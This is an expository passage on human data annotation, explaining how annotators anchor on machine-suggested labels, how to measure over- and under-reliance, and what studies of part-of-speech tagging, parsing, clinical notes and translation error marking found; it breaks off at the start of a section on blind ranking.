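# Annotation protocols for detecting and limiting anchoring on machine suggestions

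## What anchoring on a machine suggestion means and how it is measured

Data annotation, or labelling, means attaching judgments to pieces of data, such as whether an email is spam, what share of the cells in a tissue image belong to a tumour, or which of two chatbot answers is better. Developers train AI systems on these judgments, and researchers use them to measure how well the systems work. Often a model now proposes a label, a score or a draft, and a person then checks it. Anchoring occurs when the person's label ends up closer to the model's proposal than it would have been if the person had judged the item alone.

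The term "anchoring" comes from psychology. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, observed that people often estimate a quantity by adjusting from an initial value, and that they adjust too little. In one demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 for subjects who got a 10 and 45 for those who got a 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

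A number from a wheel of fortune contains no information about the United Nations, so any movement toward it is a mistake. Anchoring among annotators is hard to measure mostly because a competent model's label does contain information about the item, so moving toward it may be justified.

### The parts of a labelling project

An annotation project starts with items (sentences, images, recordings), annotators who label them, and guidelines that define the labels and settle hard cases. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, audited 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing. They count any setup in which annotators follow the same instructions on the same data as one task. Annotators may be crowdworkers who spend half an hour on the job or people with long training. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic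 Annotations*, worked with five students who had spent two months learning the guidelines for marking up grammar through tutorials, practice batches and meetings to resolve disagreements.

To score anyone's labels, a project also needs a reference standard, the set of labels it treats as correct (many papers call it a gold standard). Usually, several people label the same items independently and then resolve their differences. For their audit, Kunilovskaya and colleagues had two people label each task and discuss their disagreements, and a third person settled any that remained. The work covered 72 tasks and cost about €6,300 in staff time, which helps explain why teams want help from a model.

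In this field, a suggestion is any label, score, highlighted span or draft that a model produces and a person sees while labelling the same item. In pre-annotation, the model fills in the labels before a person corrects them. The usual control condition is from-scratch labelling, with no suggestion on the screen.

In preference rating, a rater reads a prompt and two model answers and chooses the better answer. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a system that scores answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) sped up its rating by having language models check the more objective pairs in batches before the annotators judged them. Raters who work this way still read the answers, but a machine's verdict is already available to them. When the choice is a matter of taste, there may also be no reference standard apart from what raters prefer, which makes it hard to tell afterwards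 whether the verdict influenced them.

### Why agreement does not prove anchoring

If annotators' final labels match the model's suggestions 94% of the time, the annotators may have been rubber-stamping, that is, accepting suggestions without examining the items. But the same agreement rate could also occur if the model is right 94% of the time and careful annotators reached the same answers by themselves. An annotator who accepts a good suggestion has done the job properly.

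Low agreement with a machine's suggestions does not show that annotators decided independently, either. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), participants labelled items, saw an AI's labels and could then revise their own. They changed about 16% of their first decisions on average, yet about 52% of their final labels still differed from the AI's. The disagreement rate alone would therefore understate the AI's influence.

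What settles the matter is the same items labelled without the suggestion. If *s* is the label that the model proposes for an item, then

anchoring effect = P(annotator gives *s*, having seen *s*) − P(annotator gives *s*, having seen no suggestion)

where P is the rate across annotators and items. The second term can come from other people, whom the researchers assign at random to work unaided, or from the same people on an earlier occasion.

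Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, took the first route. Crowdworkers tagged 200 excerpts from New York community conversations about Covid-19 and vaccines, with five people tagging each excerpt in each condition. Among people who saw no suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the tags that the language model GPT-4 had suggested. Among people who saw the suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen displayed them. By the formula, the anchoring effect on the majority label was 41 to 47 percentage points.

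The calculation needs no reference standard, which suits a task like this one, where reasonable people read the same excerpt differently. But it doesn't show whether the labels got better or worse. It counts an annotator as moving toward the suggestion whether she reread the excerpt and noticed something she had missed or clicked "accept" without reading. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which suggestions were right.

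### Measures of error

With a reference standard in hand, every decision about a suggestion falls into one of four cells. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, set them out this way:

| | Suggestion is right | Suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator accepts it | correct | undercorrection |
| Annotator rejects it | overcorrection | correct |

The rates follow directly:

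undercorrection = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions

overcorrection = right suggestions rejected ÷ all right suggestions

accuracy = (right suggestions accepted + wrong suggestions rejected) ÷ all suggestions

None of these measures has a baseline, which matters most for undercorrection because models tend to fail on hard items, and people may fail on many of the same ones. If annotators accept 60 out of 100 wrong suggestions but would have got 50 of those items wrong unaided, the suggestions added only 10 errors.

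Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, build the baseline in. They worked at Google DeepMind with raters who checked the facts in AI-written sentences, and they split the results by whether the AI's verdict was right:

over-reliance = error rate with a wrong suggestion − error rate on the same items with no suggestion

under-reliance = error rate with a right suggestion

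Over-reliance is defined as a difference, so it can be zero or negative, but under-reliance is an error rate, which stays above zero unless annotators get every item it covers right. Accordingly, Jain and colleagues found some under-reliance with every form of assistance they tried, including forms that clearly helped.

Many papers use the term automation bias instead, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. It overlaps with anchoring, but one can occur without the other. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate on the screen. They measured automation bias by counting the cases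 in which an expert was right alone but wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate, which made up about 7% of all assisted judgments. They measured anchoring as movement toward the AI's estimate, whether or not it did any harm. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing, so an expert could move a long way toward the AI's figure without making an error by this measure.

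### A worked example

In a hypothetical study, a model labels 1,000 online comments as abusive or acceptable and gets 900 right. One group of annotators labels all the comments from scratch, and a comparable group labels them while seeing the model's suggestions.

| | Items | Right from scratch | Right with suggestions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 900 | 810 | 882 | +72 |
| Model is wrong | 100 | 70 | 40 | −30 |
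| All items | 1,000 | 880 | 922 | +42 |

Accuracy rises from 88% to 92.2%, a worthwhile gain that also beats the model's own 90%. The overcorrection rate is 2% (18 of the model's 900 correct suggestions), and the undercorrection rate is 60% (60 of its 100 wrong ones). Unaided annotators got 30 of those 100 items wrong, so over-reliance is 60% minus 30%, or 30 percentage points. This amounts to 30 correct judgments lost on the items where the model errs and a human check was most needed.

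The anchoring effect combines the help and the harm. With only two possible labels, anyone who errs on an item that the model got wrong has given the model's label. From-scratch labels therefore match the model on 810 + 30 = 840 items, and assisted labels match it on 882 + 60 = 942. The difference is 10.2 points overall, made up of 8 points on the items where the model is right and 30 points where it is wrong. Suggestions come out ahead here only because there are nine right ones for every wrong one. If both rates of pull stayed the same and the model were right on just 700 items, annotators would gain 56 correct labels and lose 90. The break-even point is a model accuracy of about 79%. (In practice the rates would probably move as well, since people may notice that a model is poor.)

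If the team uses the assisted labels as its reference standard, the model matches 942 of 1,000, so its measured accuracy is 94.2%, although its true accuracy is 90%. The 60 model errors that annotators let through count as correct answers. Labels made from scratch would understate the model's accuracy, at 84%, because the annotators' own mistakes would count against it.

The same thing happens with real data. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 by its F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. The same GPT-4 output averaged 0.47 when scored against labels from unassisted crowdworkers and 0.79 when scored against labels from crowdworkers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

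Anchoring can also inflate agreement among annotators, which projects commonly report as a sign of quality, because two people who accept the same wrong suggestion agree with each other. Berzak and colleagues cite an early experiment on part-of-speech labels in which agreement was 92.8% when annotators worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. Some of that rise may be real improvement, but the agreement figure alone can't show how much. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate quality whenever everyone saw the same pre-annotations.

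### When the annotator's first answer is known

Comparing two groups yields net changes only. The loss of 30 correct judgments could hide 35 people who went wrong and 5 who went right. Recording each person's own answer before the suggestion appears removes this uncertainty. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lays out four outcomes for the cases where the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is correct:

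- The person was right, the advice was wrong, and the person held firm (correct self-reliance).
- The person was right, the advice was wrong, and the person switched (over-reliance).
- The person was wrong, the advice was right, and the person switched (correct AI reliance).
- The person was wrong, the advice was right, and the person held firm (incorrect self-reliance).

Where the first answer and the advice already agree, the final label reveals nothing about reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make this part of their definition:

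reliance level = P(final answer is the AI's, given that the AI's answer and the person's own answer differ)

Now suppose the same people labelled the 1,000 comments twice and nobody moved away from a suggestion. Person and model differ on 160 items. The model is right on 90 of these, and the annotators switch on 72. The person is right on the other 70, and the annotators switch on 30. The annotators therefore switch on 102 of the 160 items, a reliance level of 64%. They were evidently using some judgment, since they switched on 80% of the disagreements when the model was right and 43% when it was wrong.

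Guo and colleagues object to the common standard under which people should accept the AI's answer when it is correct and reject it when it is not, because a person making the decision doesn't know whether the AI is correct. If all she knows is that the model is right in 90 of these 160 disagreements, her best policy is to side with it every time, and she will then accept 70 wrong suggestions without having been careless. Guo and colleagues therefore separate the loss in performance that comes from following the AI too often or too seldom from the loss that comes from failing to tell when it is right. In the example the second loss is large, since annotators who switched the same 102 times but chose the occasions perfectly would have finished with 958 correct labels instead of 922. The two losses may also need different remedies. Guo and colleagues suggest that telling people how accurate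 the AI is could correct a mistaken belief about it, whereas a failure to process the information in front of them might call for better incentives or a design that makes them think before they answer.

The size of a published rate depends on its denominator. On the same assumptions, those 30 lost judgments are 30% of the items the model got wrong, 43% of the cases where a person had been right and the model wrong, and 3% of all assisted judgments. The 7% that Rosbach and colleagues report is a share of all assisted judgments, so it does not mean that their pathologists resisted wrong advice 93% of the time.

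### Explanations for the pull

Researchers have offered several reasons why labels drift toward suggestions. The simplest is effort, since accepting takes one click, while disagreeing takes thought and often typing. Beck and colleagues borrow this explanation from research on how people code survey answers, along with the use of mental shortcuts, trust in or liking for the source, and an expectation that a system's output follows some logic, so an odd-looking label must have a reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people overlook cues that would reveal an error, or regard the system's judgment as better than their own. In Tversky and Kahneman's original account, people start from the given value and stop adjusting too soon. These causes can all operate at once, and a higher acceptance rate is consistent with any of them, but they suggest different remedies. If effort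 were the only cause, making corrections easier or paying for accuracy should reduce anchoring, but payment did not reduce it in the wheel-of-fortune experiment.

### What different studies compare

Studies of anchoring differ mainly in what they hold the assisted labels up against.

- Studies of speed and accuracy set the correction of machine labels beside from-scratch labelling, and count hours and errors.
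- Other researchers take two finished sets of labels for the same items, one made with suggestions and one without, and look for drift toward the model and for inflated scores.
- In planted-error experiments the researchers decide which suggestions are wrong, as Beck and colleagues did with greenhouse-gas figures from company reports, and count how many of the errors annotators catch.
- A judge-first workflow compares each person's answer before the suggestion with the answer after it, often through the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance to the suggestion that the person moves.
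- Interface studies pit a screen with only "accept" and "reject" against one that asks for a fuller label.
- Under confidence routing, people label only the items on which the model is unsure, and the comparison is between this mixture and either party working alone.
- Blinding studies ask whether preference ratings change when raters can't see which model or person wrote a text, or what score it received.
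- Audits of logs use acceptance rates and time per item from ordinary work. They are cheap and need no extra labelling, but they usually lack the from-scratch labels that the anchoring formula requires.

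## Speed and accuracy when annotators correct machine labels

Teams pre-fill labels mainly to save time and money, so the oldest experiments on the practice measured how long annotation took. Measured time savings range from none to more than three quarters. Much of that variation makes sense given what each task requires of annotators. Anchoring is harder to detect in the same data, because an annotator who accepts suggestions without reading them also works fast.

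### Tagging words and parsing sentences

The Penn Treebank is a collection of several million words of American English in which every word carries a part-of-speech tag, such as "plural noun" or "past participle". At the start of the project, Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz (1993), in *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*, tested whether annotators should tag text by hand or correct the output of a program called PARTS. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics each tagged four samples of 2,000 words from scratch and then corrected four others. Tagging took 44 minutes per 1,000 words on average, and correcting took 20. The corrected texts were also better. Annotators differed from a hand-checked benchmark on 5.4% of words when they tagged from scratch and on 4.0% when they corrected. (This is the early experiment that Berzak and colleagues cite for its rise in agreement.)

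The design favoured correction in two ways. All four annotators did the tagging first, so they had more practice by the time they corrected, and they had trained for 15 hours on correcting but only 6 on tagging. These advantages seem unlikely to explain all of a gap of more than two to one, but they may explain part of it.

Correction can also become too fast. Later in the project, experienced annotators proofread more than a million words of parsed text at about 4,000 words per hour, compared with roughly 750 in the first round of correction. Marcus and colleagues note that people reading at this pace catch gross errors but have no time to check, for example, whether they agree with how every prepositional phrase is attached to the rest of the sentence.

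Whereas PARTS was a single tagger with one level of accuracy, Fort and Sagot (2010) varied the accuracy in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*. They trained the same tagger on anything from 10 sentences to about 38,000, which produced eight versions with accuracies between 66.5% and 96.4%. Two annotators corrected the output of each version. With the best version, each annotator took about 2.5 minutes to correct ten sentences, compared with 7.5 and 11.5 minutes to annotate ten from scratch. Practice with the task can't explain this gain, because the annotators did the from-scratch session after the timed correction session.

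More surprisingly, the quality of the tagger hardly mattered above a certain level. Only the worst version made annotators significantly slower. They corrected suggestions that were 81.6% accurate about as fast as suggestions that were 96.4% accurate, and training the weaker of these two taggers takes just 50 hand-tagged sentences. Fort and Sagot explain this by splitting the work in two. Reading the sentence takes the same time whatever the suggestions are like, while replacing wrong tags takes time in proportion to the number of errors. Once errors are rare enough, reading accounts for most of the total. (Each annotator corrected only 20 sentences per tagger, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.)

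The 50-sentence tagger looks less attractive in terms of accuracy. Both annotators tagged 50 sentences from scratch and later corrected machine tags on the same sentences, half from the best tagger and half from the one with 81.6% accuracy.

| Accuracy | From scratch | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1, best tagger | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Annotator 1, 81.6% tagger | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Annotator 2, best tagger | 94.1% | 97.1% |
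| Annotator 2, 81.6% tagger | 94.6% | 95.2% |

The weaker annotator's accuracy improved with both taggers. The stronger one lost more than two points with the poor tagger, making errors so obvious that Fort and Sagot attributed them to lapses in concentration. With the best tagger, the same annotator's mistakes became more systematic and matched the tagger's typical errors, such as labelling a past participle as an adjective. Both annotators said they had concentrated harder without suggestions, although they also felt that fully manual work left more room for oversights. Two people and 25 sentences per condition are weak evidence, but the results are consistent with suggestions moving every annotator's accuracy closer to the machine's, which is a gain only for annotators who are less accurate than the machine.

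Parsing is slower than tagging because the annotator has to decide, for every word, which other word it depends on and in what role. Mikulová, Straka and colleagues ran the most careful of these linguistic experiments, using Czech texts, in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023). They prepared eight texts of 1,250 words and split four annotators into two pairs of similar experience. For each text, one pair corrected a parser's output while the other worked from scratch. Nobody saw the same text twice, and the pairs swapped roles with each new text, so practice affected both conditions about equally.

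Mikulová and colleagues report that annotating from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long on average as correcting the parser's output. Adding up the minutes they list for all the texts gives a ratio of about 1.4. The benefit varied widely among the four annotators. One took 2.4 times as long from scratch, another took only 1.1 times as long, and two each had a set-up in which they were slower with the parser's help.

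Annotators were about as accurate when they corrected the parser as when they worked from scratch. In the simplest set-up, they gave 95.0% of words the right parent and role with the parser and 94.5% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. Both figures were higher than the parser's own. Agreement on the roles rose from 0.96 to 0.99 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Mikulová and colleagues accept that the parser influenced people's judgments but consider this harmless because the labels were no less accurate. The way they built their reference standard gives some support to that view. They compared all four annotations of each text, two assisted and two not, and had the people who wrote the guidelines resolve the differences. A parser error that misled both assisted annotators would therefore still show up as a disagreement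 if either unassisted annotator got the word right. Mikulová and colleagues projected that annotating the project's planned two million words would take 5,400 hours from scratch and 3,400 hours with the parser and some other checking tools, saving at least $21,000 each time annotators went through the corpus.

### Clinical notes

Results on medical text are less consistent. Kuo, Huh and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Automatic Pre-annotation in Clinical Note Data Element Extraction*, cite two earlier studies of annotators who marked medical terms. Lingren and colleagues (2014) found that suggestions cut the time per term by 13.85% to 21.5%, with no loss of agreement or performance. In the other study, the two annotators who received suggestions were slower than the two who did not.

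Kuo and colleagues then tested their own system, CLEAN, which combines several language-processing programs to mark symptoms, drugs and test results before a person reviews the note. A physician and a graduate student annotated 42 notes with CLEAN and 42 others without suggestions in BRAT, a widely used annotation tool. The average note took 7.3 minutes with CLEAN and 8.3 with BRAT, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). The CLEAN notes were somewhat longer, and after adjustment for length and a few other factors, the estimated saving was 1.7 minutes per note, which was significant.

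CLEAN's advantage in quality was clearer, with an F1 of 0.896 against 0.820 for BRAT, but three features of the study make it hard to credit this to the suggestions. The physician who created the reference standard did so by correcting CLEAN's suggestions in CLEAN's interface, so a test user who missed the same error as the physician would be scored as correct. The notes in the CLEAN set also seem to have been easier for the programs, whose unreviewed output scored 0.791 on them and 0.695 on the BRAT set (for individual sentences, the gap was small and reversed). Finally, the tools differed in more than suggestions, since users complained that BRAT was slow and needed many clicks to select text.

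### Marking errors in translations

Studies of machine translation come closer to measuring anchoring. Developers compare translation systems by paying professional translators to mark errors in the output. In a protocol called Error Span Annotation, the annotator highlights each faulty stretch of text, labels it minor or major, and then scores the segment (typically a sentence) from 0 to 100. Annotators spend much of their time looking for errors, so in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had GPT-4 highlight suspected errors in advance. Annotators could delete, change or add highlights, and then chose the final score without seeing a suggested one. The annotators, who were professional translators and native German speakers, evaluated 13 German versions of English text, 12 of them produced by machines.

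| | From scratch | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per segment | 58 | 52 |
| Seconds per error span, as reported | 71 | 31 |
| Error spans per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Mean score | 81.8 | 76.7 |

Zouhar and colleagues emphasise that the time per error span fell by half. But annotators spent only six seconds less on each segment, a saving of about 10%. Most of the other gain comes from the denominator, because assisted annotators finished with more than three times as many spans, and GPT-4 had supplied 1.51 per segment before they started. Had they taken the full 58 seconds over each segment, the time per span would still have come out at 36 seconds. (Dividing 58 seconds by 0.45 spans gives 129 seconds rather than 71, so the published from-scratch figure must rest on some other calculation. The argument works with either number.)

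The extra spans help only if they mark real errors. Some surely do, since people working alone miss things. However, the mean score for the same translations also fell by five points, and Zouhar and colleagues suggest that the highlights drew attention to the negative side of each translation. If so, the highlights influenced the scores even though the machine had not suggested any. It is hard to say which average is more accurate. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared independent rounds of human error marking on data from the same 2023 translation competition and found that the marked spans matched with an F1 of only 0.51, even when any overlap counted as a match.

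A uniform drop in scores would not change the ranking of translation systems, but a bias toward particular systems would, and there is some reason to worry about one. GPT-4's own error counts and the assisted annotators both ranked a GPT-4 translation system first. That system may have been the best, but Zouhar and colleagues treat the result as a sign of bias toward systems built on the model that makes the suggestions, and propose using two different models to highlight errors. They also advise against the protocol when the labels will be used to evaluate automatic scoring methods.

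To test whether annotators were still reading, the team garbled part of some translations and did not highlight the damage. For instance, one sentence about a postponed meeting ended in "squirrels are never". Every 100 segments included 12 of these checks, which annotators could pass in three ways. Each annotator also saw the undamaged version at some other point.

| Share of checks passed | From scratch | With suggestions |
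|---|---|---|
| Gave the damaged version a lower score | 86% | 76% |
| Marked more errors in the damaged version | 54% | 61% |
| Marked the damaged words themselves | 56% | 71% |

Averaged over the three measures, annotators passed 65% of checks when working from scratch and 69% with suggestions, and Zouhar and colleagues conclude that automation bias is low. But assisted annotators were better at marking the damage and worse at lowering the score for it, and the protocol ranks systems mainly by score. The damage was also obvious, such as stray mentions of squirrels, so annotators who notice it may still miss a subtle mistranslation that GPT-4 left unmarked. And because the team planted only missing highlights, the checks do not test whether annotators would delete a false one.

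Annotators accepted fewer suggestions after the machine made mistakes. They accepted 84% of the suggested spans in the document just before a check and 73% in the document just after it. Zouhar and colleagues read this as a slight loss of trust that shows sensitivity to AI mistakes. The drop isn't obviously an improvement, because the suggestions were presumably as good after a check as before it. Annotators may have caught more false highlights or started to reject correct ones (overcorrection), and there is no way to tell which without a reference standard. The mix of edits otherwise stayed constant throughout the job, which is evidence against annotators growing lazier over time but is compatible with heavy reliance from the first item.

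The larger saving came from not showing some segments to people. GPT-4 found no errors in 24% of segments, and annotators who reviewed these marked nothing in almost nine in ten of them. A project that uses a simple form of confidence routing, either giving such segments a score of 100 or dropping segments in which GPT-4 finds no errors for most systems, saves up to 24% of the budget and changes the result of only one pairwise comparison between systems. The supporting evidence is partly circular, because the annotators who marked nothing were looking at segments that GPT-4 had presented as error-free. Human judgments of "no error" are also unreliable in general. Almaghout and colleagues found that independent rounds of annotation agreed on which segments were free of errors with an F1 of just 0.10, although their segments were mostly long passages, in which flawless translations are rare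 and one minor objection is enough to cause a disagreement.

In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues tested a similar workflow at Google using Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a more detailed protocol in which annotators also assign each error to a category. Eighteen professional translators revised earlier error annotations without knowing whether these came from themselves, a colleague or a machine. Revising machine annotations took less time than annotating from scratch, by 12% for Chinese to English and 2% for English to German.

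The savings were small probably because the machine had found so few of the errors. Translators working alone marked 2.7 times as many as the automatic systems did. For every 100 errors that a machine had marked, the revisers left about 48 unchanged, changed 23 to 28, deleted 25 to 29, and marked another 174 to 202. To add that many, they had to read the whole text anyway. One of the two automatic systems was the same GPT-4 tool that Zouhar and colleagues used, but in their study it marked three times as many errors as people did. Whether a tool marks too much or too little evidently depends on the annotators and their guidelines as well as on the tool.

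Riley and colleagues measured quality against annotations that people had made and revised with no machine involved. Assisted annotations matched these better than from-scratch annotations did in all but one comparison, which was a tie. This is stronger evidence than agreement among people who saw the same suggestions. But the translators had annotated the same segments from scratch before they revised the machine's version, so some of the improvement and some of the saved time may come from reading the text a second time. A second look helps even without a machine, since translators who revised their own work marked another 30 to 41 errors for every 100 they had marked at first.

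The team also tested revisers with false error marks. In one document per language pair, they marked random one- or two-word stretches as major errors where none of three earlier annotators had found anything wrong, and mixed these with real errors that a person had marked. Revisers left 13% of the false marks untouched in Chinese to English and 25% in English to German. Riley and colleagues had expected almost none. The median reviser kept 9% and 14%, respectively. The averages are higher because a few people kept far more, including one English-to-German reviser who kept 79%. If that is typical, a project could avoid accepting many false marks by retraining or replacing a few annotators.

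### When checking beats starting from scratch

The time saved by language model suggestions varies widely. In *AnnoABSA* (2026), annotators who marked the opinions in short texts took 24.2 seconds per example with suggestions and 34.8 without, a saving of 30%. The same paper cites savings of 73% for spotting propaganda in tweets and 36% for labelling x-ray images. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), annotators labelled ambiguous videos in 146 seconds with assistance and 190 without, a saving of 23%. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), annotators marked which situation a sentence describes and who plays which part in it. Suggestions saved so little time on this task that speed was "not the most compelling argument" for using them. The crowdworkers who tagged community conversations with GPT-4's help were no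 faster than those who worked without it.

A simple model, which follows Fort and Sagot's split between reading and correcting, accounts for much of this. Let *s* be the time to label an item from scratch, *c* the time to check a suggestion, *f* the extra time to fix a wrong one, and *a* the share of suggestions that are right. Assistance saves time if

*c* + (1 − *a*) × *f* < *s*

or, solving for accuracy, if

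*a* > 1 − (*s* − *c*) ÷ *f*

Suppose an item takes 40 seconds to label from scratch, 15 to check and, if the suggestion is wrong, another 45 to fix. Fixing takes longer than labeling from scratch because the annotator has to remove the old label as well as supply a new one. Correcting suggestions then saves time only if their accuracy, *a*, exceeds 1 − 25/45, or 44%. At 90% accuracy the average item takes 19.5 seconds, about half the from-scratch time. Even with perfect suggestions, each item would still take 15 seconds to check.

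Suggestions can therefore be wrong quite often and still save time. A parser accuracy of 55%, reported secondhand for Ulinski and colleagues (2016), would also be above the 44% break-even point, but the 44% is based on made-up times, and parsing has its own. If checking a parse took 30 seconds instead of 15, the break-even accuracy would rise to 78%. Fort and Sagot found a different threshold, between 66.5% and 81.6%, above which better suggestions stopped making annotators noticeably faster. In the example, raising accuracy from 81.6% to 96.4% would still cut the time from 23 seconds to 17. The curve would be as flat as theirs only if fixing a label took little time relative to reading, as it probably does when the fix is typing a two-letter tag.

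A single accuracy figure is not enough for highlighted spans, because some errors take longer to fix than others. Marcus and colleagues saw that annotators could delete a pair of brackets in a parsed sentence much faster than they could create one, so they left in some brackets that annotators would usually have to delete. Zouhar and colleagues had the same reason for choosing a tool that marks too much, and Kuo and colleagues had CLEAN mark anything that at least one of its component programs had picked out. This saves time, but it also determines the direction of any anchoring. If annotators fail to delete some of the surplus, the finished labels will mark too many errors or symptoms, which is likely to lower the average score for translations.

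*The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, which describes 2,100 pathology reports marked for names and other identifying details, reports that suggestions sped up the work with little difference in quality. It warns, however, that the hours spent tuning the tool to Australian records must be counted against the time saved. In the example above, with suggestions that are 90% accurate, the time saved would make up for 20 hours of tuning only after about 3,500 items.

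The most serious gap in the model is that it assumes annotators fix every wrong suggestion. If they accept a share *u* of the wrong ones (the undercorrection rate), the average time becomes

*c* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *u*) × *f*

When 80% of the machine labels are correct and annotators check them carefully, an item takes 24 seconds. If the annotators miss 60% of the errors, it takes 18.6 seconds, and the project looks more efficient. An annotator who spends three seconds per item and accepts every label is faster than one labeling from scratch, even if every machine label is wrong. Time savings should therefore be judged alongside a measure of errors. The same applies to accept-or-reject screens, which make accepting a label even faster.

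### Practice effects and shared suggestions

Annotators get faster with practice, so the order of conditions can create or hide a time saving. Fort and Sagot describe an experiment by Rehbein and colleagues (2009) in which six annotators assigned words to the kinds of situation they evoke. Suggestions produced no direct gain in speed, but Rehbein's team thought a training effect had probably hidden one. Swapping conditions between groups, as Mikulová and colleagues did, solves most of this problem. *Using Nonexperts for Annotating Pharmacokinetic Drug-Drug Interaction Mentions in Product Labeling* offers another solution for studies in which everyone follows the same order. Its participants annotated one batch of drug labels without help, two with increasing amounts of help, and a final batch without help. The difference between the first and last batches gives an estimate of how much they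 had learned.

The small number of annotators is a harder problem to solve. The studies of tagging, parsing and clinical notes described here had between two and four people per experiment, and the benefit can vary widely between people. A project that hired only the Czech annotator who worked 2.4 times as fast with the parser would reach a very different conclusion from one that hired only her slowest colleague. Adding more sentences or notes makes the estimate for each person more precise without making two people representative of annotators in general.

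Agreement between annotators is sometimes used as a stand-in for quality, though it can rise when accuracy does not. When Fort and Sagot's two annotators corrected the output of the best tagger, their agreement rose from 0.947 to 0.983 on a scale similar to kappa, while one annotator's accuracy rose by three points and the other's stayed flat. In the study by Zouhar and colleagues, the correlation between two annotators' scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53. They also drew small random subsets of segments and checked how often these ranked pairs of translation systems in the same order as the full data did. With ten segments, the figure was 84.4% for assisted annotators and 81.9% for unassisted ones. They argue that this cannot be automation bias because only the annotators assign the final scores, but the annotators did so after looking at the same highlights. GPT-4 alone reached 85.7% on this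 test, higher than either group, because scores from a single model contain no disagreement between annotators.

Suggestions can make labels more uniform while also spreading mistakes. In *SemClinBr*, a project on Portuguese clinical notes, the annotation tool based its suggestions partly on terms that people had already labelled. The suggestions saved considerable time, but the team found from analysing annotation errors that the tool had helped spread inconsistencies through the corpus.

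Having annotators repeat part of the data without suggestions can show whether the suggestions inflated agreement. *Digital Registrar* reports that two pathologists reached a kappa of 0.844 when correcting a language model's drafts of structured cancer records. Both then annotated 196 of the cases again without the drafts. Kappa did not change in 72 of the 93 combinations of annotator, organ and field, and the average shift was 0.015. This result supports the agreement figure, and the check took only modest extra work. It is weaker evidence against anchoring, because the pathologists had already seen the model's answers and may have remembered some of them. Giving the same cases to pathologists who had never seen the drafts would have removed that doubt.

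## Comparing finished labels made with and without suggestions

Researchers give the same items to separate groups of people so that memory of the suggestions doesn't affect the comparison. One group labels the items from scratch, another corrects model A's output, and ideally a third corrects model B's. The researchers then score both models against each finished set of labels. They don't need to plant errors or know the right answers beforehand.

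If each of two models outscores the other on labels that people made by correcting its own suggestions, then the labels depend on which model's suggestions the annotators saw. A third group labels from scratch because models tend to make many of the same mistakes. A mistake that both models make can raise both scores on both corrected sets, and only a comparison with labels from people who saw neither model's suggestions will reveal it.

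### Two parsers and three sets of labels

Berzak and colleagues followed this plan with two programs that parse sentences, called Turbo and RBG. Their texts were 360 sentences, or 6,979 words, from essays by upper-intermediate learners of English. For each sentence, they assigned their five trained students at random to five jobs:

1. The first student annotated the sentence from scratch.
2. The second reviewed and corrected the first student's work.
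3. The third corrected Turbo's output.
4. The fourth corrected RBG's output.
5. The fifth judged which version was best wherever the three results differed.

The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a program had produced each annotation. To discourage them from approving annotations without checking, the team put a # sign after every word, and the reviewer had to delete the sign to approve the line. The students had also spent five months annotating text from the same source. These conditions should have made anchoring weaker than in an ordinary project.

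The team then scored both parsers against each finished set using the labelled attachment score, which is the percentage of words to which a parser gives the right parent and role.

| Reference standard | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-based labels | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Corrections of Turbo's output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| Corrections of RBG's output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The two parsers are practically tied on the human-based labels. On each of the other two sets, the parser that supplied the suggestions scores higher, by 4.30 points for Turbo and 3.45 for RBG. The average, 3.88 points, measures the bias toward the parser that supplied the suggestions. A team that had corrected only one parser's output would have concluded that this parser was clearly better.

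Turbo also scores 2.13 points higher on the corrections of RBG's output than on the human-based labels, although nobody who made those corrections had seen Turbo's answers. RBG gains 2.81 points in the reverse case. The average gain of 2.47 points measures the pull toward answers that both parsers give. The two parsers gave the same parent and role for 87% of words. Together the two components add about 6.3 points to a parser's score. Turbo's measured error rate falls from 17.7% to 10.8% without any change to the parser. For part-of-speech tags, on which the programs were already about 95% accurate, the measured error rate halves.

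The shared component is harder to notice because it raises both parsers' scores by similar amounts. A comparison between the parsers still looks fair, and a team whose only labels are corrected machine suggestions sees nothing wrong.

### The blind ranking

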